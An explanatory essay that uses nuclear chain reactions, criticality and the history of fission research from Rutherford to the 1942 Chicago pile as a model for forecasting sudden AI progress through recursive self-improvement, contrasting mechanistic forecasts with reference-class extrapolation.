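# The nuclear chain reaction as a model for sudden technological change, and how far it fits AI

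## Chain reactions, thresholds and two ways to forecast

In a nuclear chain reaction, an atomic nucleus splits and releases neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Reactors and nuclear weapons both use this process. Nuclear weapons are the best-known technology whose abrupt arrival followed from theory rather than a trend, so people who forecast abrupt progress in artificial intelligence (AI) use them as an example. According to Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), no explosive made by 1940 was even twice as powerful as TNT by weight. Five years later the atomic bomb had raised the ratio to 4,500, and by 1960 it was about 5 million. The record of earlier explosives gave no reason to expect either figure, but physicists had reason to expect a very large jump because they understood how a chain reaction would work.

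AI Impacts is a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI. Its case study *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* notes that people often informally cite the bomb as an example of a discontinuity, a jump worth many years of earlier progress. Grace points out that the usual comparison with AI is instead about a single pile of uranium, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as someone adds a little more material. A pile can behave like that whether or not it ever leads to a better explosive.

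Recursive self-improvement means AI contributing to the research that makes better AI, which then contributes more. An intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good introduced in 1965, is a rapid escalation of AI capability produced by such a loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" in a purely structural sense, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through human researchers, AI agents and computers together, with no single program rewriting its own code. Some journalists define recursive self-improvement more narrowly. In *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, Scribner (2026) defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. AI researchers remain divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*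 (2026). In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (September 2026) reported a warning from prominent figures in the field that nobody is ready for one.

### Fission and the multiplication factor

An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines the element, and atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are its isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. This process, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons, with an average of 2.42 if the incoming neutron was slow. Uranium-238 is much less useful because it tends to capture neutrons without splitting. Reactor designers partly compensate by adding a moderator, a light material such as water or graphite that slows neutrons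 to speeds at which uranium-235 is far more likely to split.

Each fission in uranium releases more than two neutrons, and only one is needed to cause the next fission. Uranium ore still does not explode in the ground, because most neutrons never cause a fission. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the official 1945 American account of the bomb project, lists what can happen to them. A neutron can escape from the uranium, be captured by the uranium without splitting it, be captured by an impurity, or cause a fission. The chain reaction runs only if the surplus from fission exceeds all the losses.

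Physicists describe this balance with the multiplication factor k, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to calculate with, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. An assembly is subcritical when k is below 1, critical when k equals 1 and the reaction just sustains itself, and supercritical when k is above 1. A power reactor running at a steady output is critical, so the term does not imply danger.

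The US Department of Energy's textbook *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* shows where k comes from, using an example that starts with 1,000 neutrons in a reactor. A few of them cause extra fissions while still fast, which brings the total to 1,040. As these neutrons slow down, 140 leak out of the core and uranium-238 captures 180, leaving 720 slow neutrons. Another 100 then leak out, materials other than fuel absorb 125, and the fuel absorbs the remaining 495. Not every absorption in the fuel causes a fission, but on average each yields about 2.02 new neutrons, and 495 times 2.02 is about 1,000. The next generation is therefore the same size as the last, so k is 1.

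A change of five neutrons in a thousand is enough to make this reactor subcritical or supercritical. If the other materials absorbed 130 neutrons instead of 125, the fuel would get 490, the next generation would number about 990, and k would be 0.99. If they absorbed 120, k would be 1.01.

### A hundred generations

As long as k stays constant, the number of neutrons after n generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

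where N₀ is the number at the start. The table follows 1,000 neutrons at three values of k.

| k | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990 | 904 | 366 | fewer than 1 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 1,010 | 1,105 | about 2,700 | about 21 million |

After one generation, the three assemblies are hard to tell apart. After a hundred, the supercritical one has more than seven times as many neutrons as the subcritical one. After a thousand, the subcritical reaction has ended and the supercritical one has grown about 21,000-fold.

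In the formula, N rises smoothly with k for any fixed number of generations. If k is below 1, the number of neutrons falls over time, but if k is above 1, it grows until heat or the break-up of the material lowers k again. A chain reaction has a threshold in the sense that a small, smooth change in k from one side of 1 to the other reverses the long-run outcome. Writers on AI have borrowed this vocabulary. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "criticality" for the point at which a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

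In real uranium, a few nuclei split spontaneously and keep adding neutrons, so the neutron population in a subcritical assembly does not die out. According to the IAEA text, it settles at S/(1 − k), where S is the number of neutrons that the source adds in each generation. If the source adds 100, the population settles at 500 when k is 0.8, 1,000 at 0.9, 10,000 at 0.99 and 100,000 at 0.999. At k = 1 there is no steady level. Anyone who knows what to measure can therefore see the threshold approaching, and in 1942 physicists in Chicago used a calculation of this kind to locate a threshold before they reached it.

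### Generation time

The multiplication factor fixes how much a reaction grows with each generation but not how long a generation lasts. The generation time is the time from one fission to the next fission that it causes. For k only slightly above 1, the time a population takes to double is roughly

0.69 × generation time ÷ (k − 1)

so halving the generation time speeds up growth exactly as much as doubling the excess of k over 1.

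At k = 1.001, a population doubles in about 693 generations. *Generation Time*, a training text on reactor physics, describes a reactor in which a generation takes 0.00005 seconds, counting only the neutrons released at the moment of fission. Doubling would then take about a thirtieth of a second, too fast for any operator. In practice, about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 emerge seconds to a minute later, which lengthens the average generation to 0.0813 seconds and the doubling time to nearly a minute.

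In a bomb, k is well above 1 and a generation lasts on the order of a nanosecond, a billionth of a second. If every fission caused two more, about 81 doublings would turn one neutron into as many neutrons as there are atoms in a kilogram of plutonium. At a nanosecond each, the doublings would take less than a ten-millionth of a second.

In the AI version of the loop, the generation time is the time between one AI system and the successor it helps to build. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a first system creating a second, which can create a third, and so on. If two such loops had the same gain at every step, but one took a year per step and the other a week, the second would run about fifty times as fast.

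### Critical mass

The amount of uranium matters because some neutrons escape before they can cause another fission. Fission produces neutrons throughout the material, but they can escape only through its surface. Doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight but its surface by only four, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. At a certain radius, just enough neutrons stay inside for k to reach 1. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction for a given shape, density and surroundings.

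Adding material reduces only the share of neutrons lost to leakage. Fission and capture without fission both happen throughout the volume, so their relative shares stay the same however large the lump is. In the DOE example, the same mixture would have a k of about 1.34 in an infinitely large reactor, where no neutrons could leak out, and leakage lowers this to 1. If k is below 1 even at infinite size, no amount of the mixture will sustain a reaction, so it has no critical mass.

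The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *Critical mass*, objects to quoting a single critical mass for each material. The usual figure for uranium-235, about 50 kg, is correct for a bare solid sphere at normal density. A heavy shell that reflects escaping neutrons back inwards cuts this to between 10 and 15 kg. A hollow sphere or a cylinder can contain more than 50 kg without reacting, because it has more surface for its volume. Density matters because a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus on its way out when the nuclei are closer together. The Nagasaki bomb held 6.2 kg of plutonium, which is subcritical as a solid sphere at ordinary density. Conventional explosives made it supercritical by squeezing it to about two and a half times that density.

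An accident at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, illustrates the same point. The physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a neutron reflector partly off a plutonium core. The screwdriver slipped, the reflector dropped into place, and the assembly went briefly critical, although Slotin had added no plutonium. The radiation killed him, but there was no explosion, which shows that the critical mass alone is a poor guide to how much energy a reaction will release. Wellerstein estimates that even 50 kg of uranium-235 in a bare sphere would probably only blow itself a few feet apart and stop, though it would irradiate anyone nearby.

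### Forecasting from a mechanism and from the record

Calculating k is an example of mechanistic modelling, in which a forecaster derives a prediction from how the thing works. For example, if a tap delivers 10 litres a minute into an empty bath that holds 150 litres, the bath will overflow after 15 minutes. Someone who knows those two numbers can predict this without ever having seen a bath overflow. Someone who had only watched the water rise steadily for 15 minutes might expect it to keep rising in the sixteenth.

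Reference-class extrapolation means predicting from the past record of things that the forecaster judges similar. A family uses it when they expect their new kitchen to take ten weeks because their neighbours' kitchens took about that long. They can make this forecast without knowing anything about plumbing. The method is useful because people who reason from the details of their own project tend to underestimate how long it will take, and because the past record already includes delays that nobody expected.

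The weak point of forecasting from a reference class is the choice of class. The estimated risk that a particular aircraft will crash depends on whether one counts all aircraft, only that model, or only that airline's fleet, and the statistics don't show which to use. In 1940, the obvious class for an atomic bomb was chemical explosives, which would have given a far too low estimate of its power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, an essay on the prospects for self-improving AI, similarly criticized the assumption that a uranium pile of 57 layers should behave much like one of 56.

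Mechanistic models fail differently, in that sound reasoning can still give a useless answer if the inputs are poor. *Statement Of The Problem* describes how physicists in 1940 could calculate the critical size in principle, but knew the relevant constants so badly that their estimates differed widely. For a bomb of uranium-235, they commonly quoted anything from one to a hundred kilograms. They could narrow the range by measuring how readily nuclei of each material absorbed neutrons of different speeds, and then calculating. Or they could skip the theory, mix uranium with various moderators and observe the result. The American project used both methods.

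## 1903 to 1941: from known energy to a calculated bomb

Physicists knew roughly how much energy atoms hold 35 years before anyone discovered fission. In 1902 Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, explained radioactivity as the disintegration of atoms. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, counts this theory among Rutherford's most important contributions. A year later the two men estimated that a gram of radium would give out at least 100 million calories before it had all decayed. Burning hydrogen in oxygen, the most energetic chemical reaction they knew of by weight, releases about 4,000 calories per gram of water produced. They concluded that radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and possibly a million times as much.

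Atomic masses later gave further evidence that atoms hold large amounts of energy. From 1919, Francis Aston at Cambridge used an instrument that compared the masses of individual kinds of atom. A helium atom weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen atoms that could in principle form it. By Einstein's relation E = mc², the missing mass would be released as energy, so turning a kilogram of hydrogen into helium would release about as much energy as 150,000 tonnes of TNT.

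Neither result gave physicists a way to release the energy at will. Heat, pressure and chemical treatment do not change the rate at which radium decays, and half of any sample remains after 1,600 years. Nobody knew how to fuse hydrogen. In *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 newspaper report, Rutherford doubted that people could control the atom well enough to use it for work.

### "Moonshine" and the idea of a chain reaction

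Rutherford repeated his doubts about atomic energy in a speech to the British Association on 11 September 1933. Two days later in New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved hopes for atomic energy to be moonshine. The best-known wording, "such expectations are the merest moonshine", comes from a summary in the journal *Nature*, which Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) reprints. *Reminiscences* also gives a version from a biography of Rutherford, in which he denied that physicists could control atomic energy to any commercially useful extent and added, "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so."

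The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends the speech, often cited as a great scientist's blunder, on the grounds that Rutherford was discussing nuclear reactions that a proton beam sets off in an accelerator. A proton that hits a lithium nucleus can release far more energy than it carries, but nearly all the protons miss, and the accelerator has to supply the energy for every one of them. Each reaction also ends without causing another, so k is zero. Rutherford was right about that process, but wrong to extend his judgement to reactions that nobody had yet found. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood how much energy the nucleus holds, and feared that people might unleash it before they had learned to live in peace.

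Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in a London newspaper. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when it occurred to him that if neutrons could split some element, and the element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. It was well suited to splitting nuclei because it has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it as they repel protons.

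Szilard had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. He had taken it as fiction, but now he took it more seriously. In March 1934 he began to file patent applications that described the laws of a chain reaction, including the size at which one would sustain itself. He later said he thought this was the first time anyone had developed the concept of critical mass, although Wellerstein notes that the patent's terms were critical "thickness" and "value". Szilard assigned the patent to the British Admiralty because that was the only way he could keep it secret, and it stayed secret until 1949.

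He therefore knew the condition for a chain reaction almost five years before he knew of a material that met it. His first candidate was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavy enough to break up into two helium nuclei and a neutron, and Szilard thought that a passing neutron might trigger the break-up. His reasoning was sound, but the physicist Hans Bethe later found that the published mass of helium was wrong. With the correct value, beryllium is stable, and no amount of it will sustain a chain reaction.

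Szilard next planned to test all 92 elements in turn, for which he wanted £2,000. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Szilard also tried to interest G. P. Thomson, who in 1940 would become chairman of the British committee on the atomic bomb, again without success. By 1938 he was in America studying indium, which became radioactive in more ways than it should have under neutron bombardment, but that too had an ordinary explanation. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work.

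One of Szilard's 1934 patent applications listed uranium and thorium as elements whose nuclei were heavy enough to break up and release energy. Uranium later proved to be the right element, but in 1934 he had no evidence that either would give off neutrons when it broke up.

### Fission and its energy

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in 1934, and almost certainly split it. They found several new radioactive substances and attributed two of them to elements heavier than uranium. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) explains the mistake. Physicists had only seen nuclei emit particles carrying one or two units of charge, so they assumed that the products must be close to uranium in the periodic table.

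In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that bombarding uranium, which has 92 protons, with neutrons produced barium, which has only 56. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Nazi persecution in Germany, and she worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. A kind of surface tension holds the drop together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. Uranium has so many protons that the two forces nearly balance, so absorbing one neutron can stretch the drop until it divides.

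Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, gives the energy released when a nucleus divides as about 200 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Two calculations lead to this figure. In the first, the fragments together weigh less than the original nucleus by about a fifth of a proton's mass, which is equivalent to roughly 190 MeV. In the second, two fragments with 46 protons each separate with their centres about 15 million-billionths of a metre apart, and their electrical repulsion gives them about 200 MeV. Frisch also predicted that fragments with up to 100 MeV should fly out of uranium under neutron bombardment, and he detected the large bursts of ionization that such fragments would produce.

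Chemical reactions release a few electronvolts for each atom or small molecule involved. Burning a carbon atom gives about 4 eV, and the explosion of a TNT molecule about 10 eV. TNT makes an especially easy comparison because its molecule weighs almost the same as an atom of uranium-235 (227 units against 235). The energy ratio per molecule is therefore nearly the ratio per kilogram:

200,000,000 eV ÷ 10 eV ≈ 20 million

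A kilogram of uranium-235 would release about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT if every nucleus split. Wellerstein uses 18,000 tonnes as a working figure for the explosive energy, since some of the total emerges later as radioactivity or escapes. Anyone could calculate the total in January 1939. It set an upper limit for a uranium explosive but did not show that one was possible, because uranium releases energy in bulk only if each fission leads to others.

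### Fermi's ten per cent

The next question was whether fission releases neutrons. Szilard heard of Hahn's discovery in January from his friend Eugene Wigner, a physicist at Princeton, and saw at once that fission should release them. Heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. Uranium-238 has about 1.6, while stable barium has no more than about 1.5, so the fragments of a split uranium nucleus have too many neutrons at first. They might release the surplus directly, or they might turn neutrons into protons, a familiar form of radioactivity that would not help sustain a chain reaction.

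Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, had independently thought of the same possibility. The account of his reaction comes from a tape recording Szilard made around 1960, about twenty years later and after Fermi's death. Szilard had asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" The two then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons in fission and that someone could then make a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

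The anecdote has since become popular with people who worry about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, retells it with Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions were real, and ends the exchange with Fermi reconsidering. In Szilard's version, Fermi did not change his mind in the conversation, and it started a lasting disagreement. Both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions.

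Fermi's forecast is hard to score because his 10 per cent, if Szilard remembered it correctly, covered both the emission of neutrons and the feasibility of a chain reaction. The emission was soon certain, but the feasibility stayed open for almost four more years, as Fermi's own experiments showed. Despite these low odds, he began building an apparatus to look for the neutrons.

### Counting the neutrons

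Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and obtained permission to work at Columbia for three months. He and Walter Zinn, who had already built a suitable detector, ran their experiment in one afternoon, on 3 March 1939. In the setup described in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939), radium inside a block of beryllium produced neutrons, and paraffin wax slowed them before they reached a box holding 2.3 kg of uranium oxide. The detector responded only to fast neutrons, so anything it counted was likely to come from the uranium. It registered about 50 pulses a minute. When they shielded the uranium with a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, the rate fell to 5.

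The remaining 45 pulses showed that uranium was emitting neutrons. To estimate the number per fission, Szilard and Zinn lined a second chamber with uranium oxide and counted 45 fissions a minute in a surface layer that they estimated at 0.13 g. Scaled up to the 2.3 kg in the box, this meant about 800,000 fissions a minute. After allowing for the size, position and sensitivity of the detector, they arrived at about two neutrons per fission. They called this "only a rough estimate", mainly because nobody knew well how strongly helium, the gas in the detector, scattered neutrons of different energies.

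In Paris, Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski had the same idea and published first, in March. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted the American results kept secret, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed, but he saw no point in silence once the French paper was out. In April the Paris group reported 3.5 neutrons per fission, give or take 0.7. Both teams' estimates were above 1, but Szilard and Zinn's was closer to the value now accepted for slow neutrons, 2.42, which is outside the French margin of error.

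### Why more than one was not enough

The number of neutrons released per fission doesn't account for those that uranium absorbs without splitting. Anderson, Fermi and Szilard (1939), in *Neutron Production and Absorption in Uranium*, therefore measured how many neutrons uranium emits for each slow neutron it absorbs, whether or not a fission follows. This ratio is closer to k than the number of neutrons per fission is.

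They placed a neutron source in the middle of a tank of 540 litres of manganese solution and surrounded it with 52 cans, which they filled with about 200 kg of uranium oxide in some runs and left empty in others. Manganese becomes radioactive when it captures slow neutrons, so they could compare the total number of slow neutrons in the two cases by stirring the solution and measuring its activity. The activity was about 10% higher with uranium present.

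For every 100 neutrons from the source, the uranium absorbed about 50. The solution still ended up with 110, so the uranium must have emitted about 60, or 1.2 for each neutron absorbed. The team raised this figure to perhaps 1.5 to allow for neutrons that uranium had captured while they were still slowing down.

Those captures were the difficulty. At certain intermediate speeds, called resonances, uranium-238 captures neutrons very readily. Water slows neutrons quickly past these speeds, but the hydrogen in water absorbs slow neutrons too. Leaving out leakage, one can write

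k = 1.5 × p × f

where p is the share of neutrons that slow down without capture and f is the share of slow neutrons that uranium, rather than hydrogen, absorbs. For k to exceed 1, p times f has to exceed two-thirds. If both were 80%, k would be 0.96 and the reaction would die out. If both were 85%, k would be 1.08. More water raises p and lowers f, so somewhere in between there is a best mixture.

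The Columbia team's tank had 17 hydrogen atoms for each uranium atom, and the Paris experiment had 70. At both ratios, hydrogen absorbed too many neutrons for a chain reaction. When Anderson and colleagues tried to calculate the best ratio, the resonance losses were so large that they called the result "quite uncertain". Szilard recalled that they at first believed a mixture of uranium and water would work, until the physicist George Placzek visited and showed them why less water would mean more capture in the uranium. Placzek was right to doubt the mixture, because natural uranium in ordinary water does not reach k = 1. Reactors cooled by ordinary water therefore use uranium with extra uranium-235. In July 1939, Szilard turned to graphite, the material used in the 1942 pile.

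### Bohr's isotope argument

Both slow and very fast neutrons cause fission in natural uranium. Meanwhile, early in 1939, Niels Bohr had argued that the slow-neutron fissions must come almost entirely from the rare isotope uranium-235. Neutrons in a nucleus tend to pair up. Uranium-235 has an odd number of them, so an incoming neutron completes a pair and releases extra energy, enough to split the nucleus however slowly the neutron was moving. Uranium-238 has an even number, so it gains less energy from an added neutron and splits only if that neutron arrives with roughly 1 MeV of kinetic energy. Bohr and John Wheeler worked this out fully in a paper later that year.

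The argument seemed at first to make a bomb less likely. Many fission neutrons start with more than 1 MeV, but in natural uranium they soon lose energy in collisions and fall below the energy needed to split uranium-238. A moderator slows them further so that uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction, but the slowing takes time. Werner Heisenberg later explained to Hahn that a slow-neutron reaction would vaporize the material and stop before releasing much energy. An explosive would therefore need fast neutrons and nearly pure uranium-235. That isotope is chemically identical to the rest of the uranium, and Hahn recalled that the Americans had separated only a fraction of a milligram by 1939. Gottstein (2016) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that in 1941 Bohr still thought the technical difficulties of a nuclear weapon insurmountable.

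Bohr had nevertheless split one vague question into two that people could answer by calculation: whether natural uranium with a moderator could reach k = 1, and how much pure uranium-235 would make a critical mass for fast neutrons.

### From forty tonnes to 600 grams

The French physicist Francis Perrin published the first numerical estimate of a critical mass in May 1939. He calculated about 40 tonnes of natural uranium oxide, or 12 tonnes with a surrounding layer to send neutrons back in, according to Reed's *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*. Reed treats this as an estimate for fast neutrons. If that is right, no figure could have been correct, because natural uranium has no critical mass for fast neutrons. In *A reader Inquires* (2004), Reed found no earlier use of the phrase "critical mass" than Perrin's *masse critique*.

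Rudolf Peierls, a German-born refugee at the University of Birmingham, submitted a more careful treatment in June. In *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Reed calls it the first detailed analysis of the physics. Peierls derived a formula for a pure fissile material but put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the necessary constants only roughly. He had no particular obtainable material in mind.

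Frisch had also moved to Birmingham by then. According to Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. Both men counted as enemy aliens, and they were free to work on fission partly because the authorities thought it less sensitive than radar. Using Peierls's formula and rough constants, they calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

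Frisch and Peierls were alarmed enough to write to the British government at once. The general summary of *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* estimates that the explosion would be about equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. They also warned about the radioactivity it would spread. Reed notes that a typical bomb of the period weighed 500 pounds, and calls the estimate of 1,000 tons very conservative. Frisch and Peierls wrote this without any direct experiment on separated uranium-235.

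Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was far too low. The modern value for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 is about 46 kg, usually rounded to 50 kg, which is roughly 77 times their figure. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) traces the error to the fission cross-section, the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron that could split it. Frisch and Peierls assumed a cross-section of 10 barns for fast neutrons (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), and the best value today is 1.2 barns.

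With a larger cross-section, neutrons hit a nucleus sooner, so fewer escape and a smaller sphere is enough. The mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so a radius about four times too small gives a mass more than 70 times too small. The cross-section was off by a factor of eight, but the radius was off by a factor of only about four, because real neutrons also bounce off nuclei without splitting them and so take longer to reach the surface.

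Mark Chadwick thinks the 10 barns probably came from a measurement made in Paris, which covered everything that natural uranium does to fast neutrons, including scattering, rather than fission alone. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) defends the choice as not unreasonable at the time. But better evidence was already in print in Bohr and Wheeler's 1939 paper, which Frisch and Peierls knew. It reported that Merle Tuve, in Washington, had measured a fission cross-section of 0.003 barns in natural uranium for 0.6 MeV neutrons. By Bohr's argument, such neutrons are too slow to split uranium-238, so the fissions must have come from the one atom in about 140 that is uranium-235. Multiplying 0.003 by 140 gives a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235.

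### The MAUD committee

The memorandum led to a committee under G. P. Thomson, code-named MAUD, which began work in 1940. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson arranged for them to act as consultants. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, was a member, and he did know Tuve's measurement of 0.4 barns. He saw that 10 barns must be much too high and that the critical mass must be larger. He also suspected that 0.4 was too low, since it was well below the physical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. He remembered Bohr's view that a fast-neutron fission cross-section should not exceed that size. The true value, 1.2 barns, lies between 0.4 and 1.7. To narrow this range, Chadwick set up measurements at the Liverpool cyclotron in 1940 and 1941, with Frisch's help.

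| Estimate | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Perrin, May 1939 | natural uranium oxide | 40 tonnes (12 with a reflecting layer) |
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | pure uranium-235 | 0.6 kg |
| MAUD committee, 1941 | pure uranium-235 | 9 to 43 kg |
| Modern value, bare sphere | pure uranium-235 | about 46 kg |

According to Mark Chadwick, James Chadwick played a leading role in writing the committee's 1941 report. The members judged that a uranium bomb was feasible and likely to be decisive in the war. An American review under Arthur Compton reached the same conclusion and called it "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be".

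The memorandum's central claim had survived a 77-fold correction to the mass because it did not depend on the exact figure. *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes the key finding as a quantity small enough for an aircraft to deliver. The largest bombers of the war could carry about 10 tonnes, so they could have carried 600 grams or 46 kilograms, but not 40 tonnes. The mistake did matter for the cost of the project, because it made separating uranium-235 look like a far smaller job than it was, and no one yet knew how to do that on a large scale.

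In October 1941 James Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that, given pure uranium-235, the chance of producing an explosive reaction was 99%. Fermi's estimate less than three years earlier was only 10%, but it was for natural uranium, and he made it before anyone had measured how many neutrons fission releases. Chadwick's figure assumed a supply of the separated isotope, which then existed only in minute samples.

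### Heisenberg's estimates

Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German uranium project, started from the same published physics but gave very different critical masses at different times. Gottstein lists several. An anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in early 1942, which historians usually attribute to Heisenberg, put the critical mass of uranium-235 at 10 to 100 kg. That June, when Field Marshal Erhard Milch asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a city like London, Heisenberg reportedly answered that it would be the size of a pineapple. The physicist Manfred von Ardenne remembered him saying that a few kilograms would be enough.

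On 6 August 1945 Heisenberg was one of ten German scientists interned at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge where the British had hidden microphones. When news of Hiroshima arrived, he did not believe the bomb was nuclear. Hahn asked why he had once spoken of 50 kg of uranium-235 and now said 2 tons. Later that evening, alone with Hahn, Heisenberg said he had never worked out the mass needed, then tried to calculate it. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 doublings of the number of neutrons. He assumed that a neutron travels 6 cm between collisions, in a random direction each time. After 80 such steps it would typically have wandered √80 × 6, or about 54 cm, so he took that as the radius of the bomb and put its mass at about a ton.

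Bernstein and Cassidy point out in *Bomb Apologetics* that a uranium sphere of that radius would weigh 13 tons. The larger mistake is in the reasoning, because whether a mass is critical depends on what happens within a single generation of neutrons. The 80 generations determine how much energy a growing reaction releases, and a neutron does not have to stay inside the material for all of them. Eight days later, Heisenberg presented an essentially correct theory in a lecture to his fellow internees.

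Historians and physicists still disagree about what Heisenberg knew during the war. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation before August 1945, and they think it absurd to suppose that he hid a deeper understanding from Hahn. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, argues that the formula in the August lecture was identical to one Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939, and that he had misinterpreted it at the time. Even in 1945 he could place the fast fission cross-section only between 0.5 and 2.5 barns, which leaves the critical mass uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

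Gottstein, who worked for many years at the institute that Heisenberg directed, takes a kinder view. He thinks Heisenberg had made only rough estimates, then spent the next three years on reactors and other physics and forgot the figure. Gottstein also reports a suggestion by Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz that Heisenberg quoted 2 tons on purpose, to hide how much he knew while he might still bargain with that knowledge. That suggestion fits badly with the later conversation, in which Heisenberg gave Hahn another wrong figure in private after the BBC had removed all doubt about the bomb. Only English translations of the recordings survive, so the record is imperfect.

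These accounts largely agree that Heisenberg did not complete a calculation of the critical mass of uranium-235 during the war, although he had most of what he needed. German officials dropped the bomb project in 1942 because they expected it to take too long and cost too much to affect the war. Frisch and Peierls had used a badly wrong constant, but they had calculated a critical mass and sent it to people who could check it.

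### What only measurement could settle

By the end of 1941, neither the energy of fission nor the existence of a threshold was in serious doubt. Any material that releases more than one neutron for each one absorbed will sustain a reaction once the losses are small enough. Szilard knew this condition in 1934, before he had a material that met it. The same condition applied to beryllium, which does not release enough neutrons. No theory of the time could calculate from first principles how many neutrons a given nucleus would release, or how often it would capture one without splitting, so physicists had to measure both.

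The accuracy physicists needed in their measurements depended on the material. In pure uranium-235, each fission releases about two and a half neutrons and few are lost except by leakage, so k can rise well above 1 if the piece is large enough. Even an estimate of the critical mass that was wrong by a factor of 77 implied a bomb that an aircraft could carry. In natural uranium with a moderator, neutron gains and losses nearly cancel. An error of a few per cent in the resonance capture, or a trace of a neutron-absorbing impurity, could determine whether k was 0.98 or 1.02, and therefore whether a reactor of any size would work. Nobody had yet built an assembly in which k reached 1.

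## 1942: a threshold calculated before it was reached

On 2 December 1942, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's sports field, Enrico Fermi's group raised k above 1 for the first time. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1 (CP-1), was a heap of about 350 tonnes of graphite bricks with 42 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide spaced through it. Before building it, the group used small test piles to establish that graphite and natural uranium could sustain a reaction if the pile was large enough. As they built the full pile, they counted neutrons to predict the layer at which it would go critical.

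### Testing the materials in small piles

The Columbia experiments of 1939 had shown how many neutrons uranium-238 captures as they slow down. Fermi and Szilard reduced this loss by spacing lumps of uranium out in graphite. A neutron that leaves a lump slows down mostly among carbon nuclei, and has often dropped below the resonance speeds by the time it meets uranium again. In a draft patent, Szilard (1943) adds that part of the capture happens in a thin layer at the surface of each lump. A given weight of uranium therefore captures fewer neutrons in large lumps than in small ones, which have more total surface.

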